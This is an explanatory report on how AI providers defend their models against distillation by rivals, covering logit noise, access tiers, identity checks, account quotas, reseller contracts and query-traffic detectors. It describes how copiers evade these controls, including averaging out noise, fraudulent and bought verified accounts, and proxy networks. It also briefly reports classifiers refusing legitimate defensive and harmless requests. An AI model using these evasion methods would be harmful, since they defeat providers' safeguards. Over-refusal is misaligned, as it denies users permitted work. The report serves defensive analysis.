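Adding a little noise to the logits hides their exact values but usually leaves the same candidate on top. More noise changes the top candidate more often. If two candidates' logits differ by 2, the leader stays ahead 92% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 76% when it is 2.

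The same σ can ruin one model and barely affect another, because some models have much larger gaps between their logits. Caliber therefore measures the noise against the model's typical lead. It takes the gap between the top two logits on each of a set of validation questions, calls the median gap S, and defines the noise level as

v = σ² / S²

It also rescales accuracy, so that 1 stands for the model's normal accuracy A₀ and 0 for guessing among K candidates:

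Ã = (A − 1/K) / (A₀ − 1/K)

As v rises, Ã falls along a similar curve for every model the researchers tested:

Ã(v) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v / v₅₀)^p)

Here *c* is a small floor, *p* sets how steep the fall is, and v₅₀ is the noise level halfway down. The provider fits these three numbers once, chooses the accuracy it wants to leave, and solves for the noise:

v = v₅₀ × ((1 − Ã) / (Ã − c))^(1/p), and σ = S√v

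Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, correctly answered 72.0% of a set of four-option exam questions. To keep three quarters of that accuracy, the provider aims for 54.0%, which gives Ã = (54 − 25) / (72 − 25) ≈ 0.62. When the researchers set the noise for this target, they measured 53.1%. Across eight language models, the average miss was 1.4% of the target and the worst was 3.4%. One shared curve avoids fitting each model separately, but it raised the average miss to 8.2% for language models left out of the fit.

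To find out what a copier would gain, the researchers had a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B, score 12,042 exam questions and trained three smaller Qwen2.5 models on the results. The table gives each model's accuracy on other questions, in percent. The labels on the last three columns show the share of the teacher's accuracy that the researchers aimed to keep.

| Model | Before copying | True scores | 95% kept | 85% kept | 75% kept |
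|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 7B | – | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| Student, 0.5B | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Student, 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Student, 3B | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

At the strongest setting, the two larger students ended up slightly worse than they had started, despite the copier's 12,042 queries. The smallest student still gained 2.3 points. This setting also lowered the teacher's score by 18.9 points, making it less accurate than the two larger students had been before any copying. A copier who mixed in a few hundred questions with known answers would notice such a drop. An honest customer whom the detector had flagged by mistake would get many more wrong answers. The milder settings do less damage but also protect less. With 85% kept, all three students still improved. Wang and colleagues caution that the differences between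 neighbouring settings are small compared with the sampling error.

Random noise also averages out. If a copier asks the same question *M* times and averages the scores, the noise variance falls to σ²/M. The researchers tested this on an image classifier. One query per image gave a student with 50.0% accuracy, four gave 56.9%, and sixteen gave 60.4%, close to the 60.5% reached without noise. Repeating each of the test's 25,000 images sixteen times takes 400,000 queries, which a provider can notice more easily. Caliber can also derive the noise from the input itself, so that repeats return identical scores. With this method, sixteen repeats gave a student with 50.3% accuracy. But a slightly different input gets fresh noise, so a determined copier can still average it out with more effort.

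The image tests also suggest that removing scores may do little to stop imitation. A student that saw only the teacher's chosen labels reached 60.5%, about the same as students that saw the full scores. When an API returns only labels, Caliber can add noise internally, but this hinders imitation only by making some of the returned labels wrong. The wrong labels cut the student's result to 44.9%, but a majority vote over 64 repeats raised it to 56.0%.

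Caliber therefore suits services that classify or rank. It doesn't yet cover free-form text, where noise on every token could compound. Most of what copiers took from Claude was free-form text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their broadest tests used image classifiers, although the reported campaigns increasingly target language models.

### Why flat prices help copiers

When customers pay per token, a copier's bill grows with the dataset. With a subscription, the bill stays the same up to the usage limit. Providers can offer generous limits because most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, but a copier will use all of it. Suppose a $200 monthly plan allows as much use as $1,000 would buy through the API. Claude Fable 5's API price is $50 per million output tokens, so a 2,000-token answer costs 10 cents, excluding input. The plan would then provide 10,000 answers at 2 cents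 each.

This alone could account for the 70% to 90% resale discounts that Uren reported if a plan allowed usage worth 3.3 to 10 times its price. But resellers can also fund discounts in other ways, such as by selling their customers' conversations, so we can't infer from the discounts how much usage the plans allow.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe pools of premium accounts that split up requests to avoid usage limits, according to Help Net Security. They advise providers to look for new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, single subscriptions with the throughput of a large company, and unusual ratios of subscription to API use. These signs are harder to interpret with coding agents, because a programmer may legitimately leave an agent running overnight or run several at once. Round-the-clock activity is therefore weaker evidence of copying than in a chat app. The agents'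 sessions are also valuable to copiers, because they record how the model reads files, runs commands and corrects its mistakes.

A provider can limit copying by charging separately for its newest model. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions until June 22, 2026, and then to require usage credits until it had enough capacity. It gave unpredictable demand as the reason and did not mention copying. The June export controls made that schedule obsolete. OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra in existing subscription allowances and sold credits for further use.

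### Dividing the logs between provider, cloud platform and aggregator

To recognise a copier, a provider needs to know who a customer is, how they pay and what they ask. A provider that sells directly can record all three. When it sells through a cloud platform such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, the platform opens the account and collects the money. The platform may also run the model on its own computers, in which case the provider sees the queries only if the contract allows it. An aggregator offers models from many developers through one API and one bill. It buys access in its own name, so the provider may see thousands of people's queries as the traffic of one large customer.

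Copiers exploit these gaps. Anthropic found proxy networks that spread traffic across its API and third-party cloud platforms, and replaced banned accounts with new ones. Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as a single operation. The US agencies describe central systems that send each request to whichever API, cloud platform or aggregator has quota left. Some of these intermediaries automatically jumble user metadata, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*.

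Selling a model through several channels can weaken the provider's control over how much one customer queries it. Suppose a provider sells through four channels, each run by a different company that investigates any customer who sends more than 10,000 requests a day. A copier who sends 9,000 a day through each channel gets 36,000 answers a day without triggering an investigation. If the four companies could match the accounts, they would see a total more than three times the threshold.

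Anthropic has tried to close part of this gap by contract. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, it requires that all traffic be kept for 30 days, including traffic through third parties. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reports that this covers customers whose earlier agreements had Anthropic keep nothing. Anthropic wants the data to defend against new attacks, including attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It promises not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Copying fits the description of an attack spread over many requests, though Anthropic did not name it as a reason for the policy.

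A thirty-day retention period is shorter than some campaigns. The Alibaba operation that Anthropic described in June lasted 45 days, so an investigator who discovered it at the end would have had only the last two thirds of the traffic. Anthropic makes a few exceptions to deletion, and a provider could also keep counts and patterns after it deletes the text. Some customers, particularly those with confidential material, will object to any retention. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI instead offers eligible API customers zero data retention and is testing a way to monitor for safety while protecting their privacy. Without stored text, a provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it cannot compare thousands of old ones after it learns what to look for.

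Logs alone also don't show which requests come from the same customer. A cloud platform could give each customer a fixed code that doesn't include their name, and send it to the model provider with every request. The provider could then add up each customer's use on that platform. To connect a customer's accounts on different platforms, the companies would have to share more, such as payment details or network addresses. Anthropic already shares technical indicators of copying with cloud providers. An aggregator may resist sharing this information because its customer list is its main commercial asset. The provider can then refuse to supply its newest models through that aggregator.

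### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

An access tier is a level of access with its own capabilities, safeguards and customer checks. Anthropic began with a single narrow tier in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Dataconomy (2026) reported that the group included around 50 organisations. The model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic feared that others would use it for attacks. Anthropic said that it would release models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

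In June Anthropic released its next model in two tiers, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both ran on the same weights. Anthropic placed classifiers, separate AI systems that look for certain kinds of request, in front of Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists four targets: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI.

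The cybersecurity and biology classifiers are meant to prevent misuse. The distillation classifier is meant to prevent copying, though Anthropic also connects it with misuse, since a rival could release the copied capabilities without safeguards. The classifier for AI development limits help with work such as building large-scale training systems or designing AI chips. Anthropic worries that this help would speed up developers who take fewer precautions, so the classifier restrains rivals even if they never train on Claude's answers.

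When a request in one of Anthropic's apps triggers a classifier, it goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. The API blocks such requests by default and returns the general reason, though developers can choose to have another model answer instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. It admitted that the classifiers would stop some harmless requests, and it initially sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus.

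The notice is fair to honest users, but it also alerts copiers. The silent switch that the US agencies recommend would avoid alerting them. A copier that accepts the switch still gets answers from Opus 4.8. Opus was the main target of the Moonshot campaigns that Anthropic reported, so the distillation classifier protects little beyond Fable's lead over Opus.

Anthropic kept the two tiers for the next version in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the two models have identical weights and describes a verification programme through which life scientists can get Mythos with fewer biological safeguards. A similar programme for cybersecurity is to follow. Anthropic also eased some limits for the public, so anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

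All of Anthropic's Enterprise customers can also use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. A copier with an Enterprise account could still collect pairs of code and findings, but could not question the model freely on other subjects. A provider can therefore sell a risky capability more widely by limiting customers to a set task and form of output.

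### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also widened access in stages, but for reasons that had little to do with copying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. This means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The two dangers OpenAI named were malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, mentioned copying.

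OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and said that paying ChatGPT subscribers and customers of Azure, Bedrock and its own API would get access over the following days. The limited start was partly for practical reasons. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it would let OpenAI add computing capacity for "a very large model".

The separate limit on hacking skills was meant to last longer. The general version reviews code for security and writes patches, but refuses more advanced tasks, such as building an exploit to prove a flaw is real. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. According to Fortune (2026), full capabilities went to a small group of "alpha testers", which included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part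 of its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity.

These safeguards miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Many defenders had already complained about frequent refusals, and in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

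### Whether vetting reduces copying

Vetting probably reduces copying a good deal as long as it covers the whole model. A reseller proxy cannot open thousands of false accounts if the provider admits only 50 known organisations. Large volumes are also easier to notice, because the provider knows each customer's normal work. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would be almost 60,000 a day from each of 50 organisations. A copier would need a member's help, a careless contractor or a stolen login. Anthropic's September report describes one attempt on a model of this class, in which Zhipu targeted Fable, the public version. This is consistent with vetting reducing copying but does not prove it.

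Restricting access delays copiers only while the restriction lasts. Mythos Preview stayed with its small group for about two months, which covered the period when a new capability is worth most. Astra's first stage was supposed to last only days. MiniMax needed less than 24 hours to redirect its traffic to a new Claude model.

Once a provider releases a general version of a model, vetting users protects only the skills withheld from that version. Fable 5 had the same weights as Mythos 5 and, according to Anthropic, performed essentially the same wherever no classifier intervened. A copier who wants skill at ordinary programming, reasoning or office work can therefore ignore the vetted tier and query the public one. The restriction still makes it harder to train a student model on advanced hacking or biology, which helps prevent misuse, but the reported copiers of Claude mainly sought other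 skills.

A provider that wants to slow copying would therefore have to restrict the skills rivals want most, such as agentic coding, which are also the skills most customers pay for. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done this for long. A cheaper option is to release a new model first through channels where the provider holds complete logs and charges by use, and to add flat-price plans, cloud platforms and aggregators later. Honest customers of the later channels would wait some weeks, and copiers would have to collect their early data through the channels the provider can monitor best.

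## Verifying customers and limiting how much they can query

A provider that sells a model to the public must decide how much verification to require before a customer's first query. An honest customer usually goes through a check once, but a copier who needs thousands of accounts must pass it thousands of times or pay others to do so. Quotas and checks depend on each other because the quota on each account determines how many accounts a copier needs, and the checks determine how much effort or money each one takes.

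### Checks from sign-up onwards

Customers give an email address and a country when they sign up. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API, and anyone who uses the API elsewhere, or offers others access to it there, risks losing their account. Customers can disguise their location, so these details are weak evidence about a single account, but they can help link several accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI treat similar registration and payment details across accounts as a sign of copying, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

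A payment card links an account to a bank, which has normally verified the cardholder. The provider can also see when many accounts share a card, as DeepSeek's accounts did. A more careful copier would spread payments across cards, and a provider that sells through a cloud platform may never see the payments.

The next step is to ask for identity documents, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every customer for them. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* listed documents that a customer might need for certain models, features or programmes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* described a similar check for certain capabilities and as part of routine reviews. Both companies ask for a photo of the original physical document and may also ask for a selfie. They don't accept photocopies, screenshots, student cards or digital IDs.

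The selfie helps show that the document belongs to the person holding it, but that person may not be the one who uses the account. In November 2026, intermediaries in Russia were paying citizens of neighbouring countries to pass Claude's check with their own documents, according to CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026). Better forgery detection would not have stopped this, because the documents were genuine.

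Limiting how often one person can verify is more useful here. When OpenAI introduced its ID check in April 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, so a willing helper could have verified four a year. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a copier needs a new helper for every account.

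OpenAI may ask an organisation for its legal name, address, registration or tax number, official documents and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for it. It may compare these with public registers and screen the applicant for risk. Anthropic asks for the organisation's name, address and registration number, plus a representative's ID. Both checks can expose an invented company, but they are less effective against a real company that someone has just registered to get access.

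Anthropic also applies an ownership test, which it clarified in a policy update that took effect on November 12, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic refuses organisations registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, and those controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. A provider needs to examine control as well as shares. If company A owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C, then A's indirect stake in C is only 36%, yet A can control C through B. Tracing such chains takes time, and public registers often don't show all of them.

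OpenAI's business check may also cover the organisation's activities or intended use. A copier can lie about this, so the answer is poor evidence at sign-up. It becomes more useful once the provider can compare it with the customer's traffic. If a firm signed up to translate manuals and then sends 100,000 programming exercises, the provider has reason to ask for an explanation.

That comparison can trigger another identity check. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company occasionally asks existing users for ID and makes no exceptions. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic may ask for documents again a few weeks after a successful check. Repeat checks can defeat a trade in verified accounts, because the buyer usually doesn't know whose documents the seller used. A provider could reserve them for when the risk changes, such as when a customer requests a much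 higher quota or switches to its newest model.

### Educational, security and start-up programmes

Anthropic has not explained why copiers preferred to open fraudulent accounts through its educational, security research and start-up programmes, or what its tighter checks on those programmes now require.

This is probably because such programmes exist to admit people who would struggle to meet ordinary requirements. Students have little payment history, and a new company has no financial accounts to show. Security researchers have good reasons to send strange or repetitive requests that would look suspicious from anyone else. The programmes also often offer discounts or free credit. Suppose a provider gives each start-up $1,000 in credit. At the 5 cents per answer assumed earlier for MiniMax, that buys 20,000 answers, so 650 false start-ups could collect 13 million answers for free.

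A provider can tighten these programmes without closing them. It could verify each applicant with the university or investor behind it, limit the total credit for each institution, and release credit in stages. Staging has little effect on genuine start-ups, because few use their full allowance in the first week.

### How many accounts a copier needs

Suppose a copier wants *V* answers, the provider allows each account *q* queries a day, and an account lasts *L* days before the provider bans it. Each account yields at most *q* × *L* answers. Over the whole campaign the copier therefore needs

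N = V / (q × L)

accounts. For 13 million queries, a cap of 100 a day and a lifetime of five days,

N = 13,000,000 / (100 × 5) = 26,000

The 500 answers per account assumed here are not far from the average of 667 in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February.

If each verified account costs *c*, the checks add N × c to the copier's total cost, or c / (q × L) per answer. Inc. Russia found verified Claude accounts on sale for an average of 8,000 to 20,000 roubles ($100 to $250, assuming 80 roubles to the dollar). The table uses the lower figure, $100.

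| Daily cap *q* | Lifetime *L* in days | Accounts *N* | Cost of accounts | Added cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 433 | $43,000 | 0.3 cents |
| 100 | 30 | 4,333 | $433,000 | 3.3 cents |
| 100 | 5 | 26,000 | $2.6 million | 20 cents |
| 50 | 5 | 52,000 | $5.2 million | 40 cents |
| 20 | 5 | 130,000 | $13 million | $1 |
| 100 | 1 | 130,000 | $13 million | $1 |

With a cap of 100 and a five-day lifetime, verification costs the copier four times as much as the answers. The $100 is a retail price, so it may not hold for 26,000 accounts. A bulk buyer might get a discount, but might also run out of people willing to lend their identity. If the campaign lasts 60 days, the copier has about 2,170 accounts active at any time and must replace 433 of them every day. Finding that many new people with acceptable documents could be harder than paying them.

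Halving either the cap *q* or the lifetime *L* doubles *N*. But a lower cap restricts every honest customer who needs more queries, while faster bans harm only those the provider bans by mistake. A provider that can reliably recognise copiers should therefore try to shorten *L* before it lowers *q*.

If accounts last and the cap is generous, as in the first row of the table, a copier needs only 433 people, as many as a medium-sized company employs. According to SecureWorld, the US agencies accuse StepFun of spreading its work over a pool of employee accounts. Employees can use their own genuine documents instead of buying other people's. A check that accepts those documents will pass them all unless it also verifies their employer.

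At the other extreme, some copiers send so few queries per account that no practical cap would affect them. On July 24 and 25, 2026, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests aimed at extracting its models' hidden reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). The requests came from more than 4,000 accounts, an average of at most four per account, or two a day. OpenAI later found a related group of more than 15,000 users and tightened its sign-up controls after shutting the campaign down. At four queries per account, 13 million queries would take 3.25 million accounts. But a copier who wants a small set of unusually valuable answers doesn't need that many queries, and even the whole Alpaca dataset had only 52,000 examples.

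A provider can also raise the cap as an account gets older. The number of accounts is then *V* divided by the sum of the daily caps over the account's lifetime. If the cap starts at 20 and rises by 20 a day, an account that lasts five days yields

20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100 = 300 answers

and the copier needs 43,333 accounts instead of 26,000. An honest customer waits until the fifth day for the full allowance. This works best when the provider bans accounts quickly, because an old account eventually earns the same cap as everyone else's.

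### Prices, deposits and proof-of-work

Raising the price per token is a crude way to deter copying. Doubling the price would cost MiniMax another $650,000 under the earlier assumptions, but it would also double every honest customer's bill.

A deposit on each new account is more selective, but it has to be larger than the copier expects to spend on that account. An account that delivers 500 answers at 5 cents each uses $25 of credit. A $20 deposit therefore costs the copier nothing extra, since the copier spends it all on answers. With a $100 deposit, the copier loses the unspent $75 whenever the provider bans an account, or $1.95 million across 26,000 accounts. But a student may not have $100 to deposit, and the provider needs a fair way to return the money to people it has banned by mistake.

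In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic and colleagues proposed requiring a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. In a common kind of puzzle, the computer searches for a number that, when combined with the query and run through a standard scrambling function called a hash, produces a code beginning with, say, 20 zero bits. This takes about a million (2²⁰) attempts on average, and each further zero bit doubles the work. The provider can check the result with a single calculation. Under the proposal, the puzzles would get harder as a customer's queries reveal more about the model, so ordinary users should notice little delay.

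The idea suited small classifiers, whose answers cost almost nothing. For a large language model, the puzzle adds little to the price. Suppose each one takes ten seconds on a processor core that rents for 5 cents an hour. For 13 million answers,

13,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 36,000 hours

36,000 hours × $0.05 = $1,800

The answers themselves cost $650,000. Each puzzle would have to take an hour to add another 5 cents per answer, and no honest customer would accept that. Making puzzles harder only for heavy users doesn't solve this, because a copier with thousands of accounts looks like thousands of light users.

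### The cost to honest customers

A daily cap of 100 requests may be generous for a person typing questions, but an automated agent that sends one every 30 seconds would reach it in 50 minutes. Over a full day, that agent would send 2,880 requests, so a provider that wants to sell agents must offer some customers caps in the thousands. It can reserve those caps for organisations that have verified their identity, explained their work and paid for some months, but this puts a new company with a legitimate agent at a disadvantage.

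Document checks also require customers to trust another company with their identity. Persona, the firm that runs Anthropic's check, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records, for instance during an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems or train models on the data. TechRadar reported that users worried about how long the companies would store their data and what else they might do with it. The data could also leak despite these promises, and customers can't replace their faces as easily as they can change a password.

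Some people have no acceptable document. Expired passports and temporary paper licences do not qualify, nor do digital IDs, even those issued by a government. OpenAI also requires an ID from a country it supports. Its limit of one account or organisation per person can exclude a consultant who manages accounts for two clients, but it also hinders copiers more than any other part of the check.

Mistakes in identity verification can be hard to correct. On OpenAI's forum, a user called ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, being rejected, and getting no second attempt. OpenAI's staff cannot override a result, though a customer who fails keeps any existing access. Anthropic allows several attempts, after which customers can ask for help. Allowing a second attempt helps honest customers, since blurred photos are a common accident, and it gives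 a copier little because the copier still needs a real person.

Nobody has published a reliable rate of wrongful refusals. In a November 2026 survey described by Inc. Russia, 50 of 76 people who had shown Anthropic Russian documents lost access to Claude, as did 16 of 33 who had shown foreign ones. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and many of the refusals were correct under Anthropic's rules because it does not support Russia. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports an industry estimate that fewer than 5% of Russian users asked to verify had succeeded, but this figure also does not separate wrongful refusals from correct ones.

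Verification delays access even for customers who pass. OpenAI warns that a new status can take time to appear in every product, and that approval for one product doesn't necessarily give access to another. Honest customers often discover the requirement on the day they need the new model, whereas experienced copiers can prepare verified accounts before a launch.

Stricter checks also lose the provider revenue. Vedomosti calculated from Anthropic's share prospectus that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion, may have come from customers Anthropic later found had broken its rules. The estimate covers all kinds of breaches by customers worldwide, so the share that came from copiers is unknown. A sales department has a reason to resist stricter checks, so it would be sensible to give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend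 on sales.

### Duties on resellers and cloud platforms

A reseller can pass every check without lying. It may be a registered company with a real director, and it may accurately describe its business as selling access to other people. The provider then knows who the reseller is but not who its customers are, so it has to require the reseller to verify them.

OpenAI adopted this approach on November 20, 2026. Model routers, AI gateways and other services that give people direct access to its models now need its approval. These services must apply safeguards consistent with OpenAI's own, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026). Infobae reported that the new policy also bans commissioning a third party to copy a model or copying one on someone else's behalf. So an intermediary that knowingly collects answers for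 a rival breaks the rules even if it never trains a model.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explained that an app that uses a model only within its own features doesn't need approval, though OpenAI's other policies still apply. Without this exception, OpenAI would have to review an enormous number of ordinary software companies. But some of the Claude transcripts that SenseTime bought came from third-party applications, and a similar app could sell its logs of OpenAI's answers without going through the review.

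Resellers have little reason to enforce such duties eagerly. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that proxy services earn more as volume rises, so a copier is a good customer. Legitimate aggregators also have weak incentives. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of OpenRouter, which lets users restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation. The setting is voluntary, so it helps honest users follow the rules but doesn't stop a copier.

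The provider's main leverage is that it can stop supplying the model. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. SpaceX makes competing models, so the risk was obvious. The two companies later agreed on stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build*. The threat seems to have produced a stricter contract, but neither company has shown how OpenAI would detect a breach.

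Cloud platforms can check customers better than most resellers because they see the account, payment, network address and prompts. But according to CNAS, Amazon Web Services promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model providers. CNAS also says it is unclear whether the platform or the developer is responsible for stopping a copying campaign. A contract could settle this and keep the privacy promise by requiring the platform to run the checks and report only the accounts it has suspended. The platform would still have less at stake than the developer, because it earns money whichever model customers choose and also hosts models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

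IAPS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop minimum standards for access controls and monitoring at smaller companies. A common standard would make it harder for copiers to move to whichever platform has the weakest checks. It would mainly help companies that want to comply but don't know how.

A contract can't bind a reseller proxy that never agreed to it in good faith. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large Chinese proxy, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses, so it already plans for lost accounts. The account formula still applies, but the copier may pay only part of the cost of replacing accounts. If a tenth of a proxy's traffic comes from a copier and the rest from programmers and students, those customers can cover nine tenths of that cost. Higher verification costs would then raise prices for all of the proxy's customers, and the copier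 would mainly see a smaller discount.

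## Detecting copying in query traffic

Some copiers will pass any identity check that honest customers can pass, so a provider also has to examine the queries its customers send. A query detector judges whether incoming queries serve to copy the model. A single query provides very little evidence, because a copier training a student model in medicine asks much the same questions as a medical student.

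Liu, Guo and Dong measured this difficulty in June 2026 by testing DATE, a program that looks for abnormal text, on individual queries from several copying methods. DATE rated a random copying query as more abnormal than a random honest one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A second method, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of honest traffic, ranked the copying query as more abnormal 70.1% of the time. A provider could not ban anyone on such evidence, so it has to examine queries in groups.

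### Warning signs and the honest customers who show them

The US agencies and Anthropic have both described what copying looks like to a provider. Anthropic looks for a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and subjects that are most valuable for training a model. The agencies' signs relate more to accounts and networks. For example, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), copiers used single accounts from many addresses. The table pairs each sign with an honest customer who would also show it.

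| Warning sign | Source | Honest customer who would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock, without idle periods | Help Net Security | A support desk with staff in three time zones |
| New account at maximum use immediately | NSA, CISA and FBI | A team that moves a finished product over from another provider |
| One subscription with the throughput of a large company | NSA, CISA and FBI | A programmer who runs several coding agents at once |
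| Unusual ratio of subscription use to API use | Help Net Security | A small firm that does all its work on a flat-price plan |
| Many accounts behaving in a coordinated way | Help Net Security | A class of students starting the same exercise |
| Similar registration and payment details | SecureWorld | A company that opens 50 staff accounts with one card |
| Sudden change in identifying metadata | Help Net Security | An office that replaces its computers or network supplier |
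| One account at many addresses | The Next Web | A salesperson working from trains and hotels |
| Frequent switching between models | SecureWorld | An app that sends easy questions to a cheaper model |
| Thousands to millions of queries on one topic | SecureWorld | An insurer sorting old claims |
| Highly repetitive prompts | Anthropic | A shop that writes product descriptions from a template |
| Focus on skills that are valuable for training | Anthropic | A software company that uses the model only for code |
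| Requests for the reasoning behind a finished answer | Anthropic | A teacher preparing worked solutions |

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large companies' ordinary work can produce several of these signals, so volume alone does not establish copying. SecureWorld adds that benchmarking, in which a customer measures a model's ability with a large set of test questions, can also produce them. Benchmarking is especially hard to distinguish from copying because copiers also use published test questions as prompts.

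A provider can still learn a good deal by combining signs. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and that 80% of copiers but only 5% of honest customers show a certain sign. The sign is then 16 times as common among copiers, and the odds that an account showing it belongs to a copier are

(1 / 999) × (0.80 / 0.05) = 16 / 999

or about 1.6%. If a second sign is equally informative and independent of the first, the probability rises to 20%. With a third it reaches 80%.

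The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the signs are independent. A programmer who leaves several agents running overnight can produce continuous use, high throughput and repetitive prompts, all for the same innocent reason, so the second and third signs add little evidence of copying. A provider learns more from signs with different causes. If 40 accounts share a payment card, send the same unusual prompt and take over from one another whenever one reaches its limit, an innocent explanation is much harder to find.

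### PRADA and SEAT

Researchers first built query detectors to protect image classifiers. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the closest earlier one. For honest customers, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. Many copying methods of the time made new images by slightly altering old ones, which distorted that curve. In the original tests, PRADA detected every attack and raised no false alarms.

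SEAT, by Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), uses a neural network trained to recognise similar images. It counts the similar pairs among an account's queries and flags the account if there are too many. Across 13 sets of honest image queries, it flagged fewer than 0.05% of accounts. Copiers who adapted to SEAT could still copy a model, but they needed between 3.8 and 16 times as many accounts.

In its original form, neither detector works well on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied PRADA to language queries, it flagged 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of copying streams. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest accounts and 15.0% of copying accounts. This is probably because someone copying a language model can send ordinary sentences instead of slight variations of one input.

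### Comparing a window of traffic with honest traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector tests whether a batch of queries, which they call a traffic window, differs as a whole from honest traffic, rather than looking for any particular habit of copiers. A window may contain the queries of one account, a group of accounts or the whole service over a short period.

The detector first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that queries on similar subjects get similar lists. The researchers used a small, publicly available embedding model for this. The detector then needs a measure of similarity between two embeddings *x* and *y*. It uses a function called a kernel, which equals 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

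k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. The researchers derived a base value for σ from the typical distance between honest queries and averaged the results for four multiples of it, so that the detector would not depend on a single choice of σ.

Next, the detector compares the window with a batch of honest queries using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a batch X of *m* queries and a batch Y of *n* queries,

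MMD²(X, Y) = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

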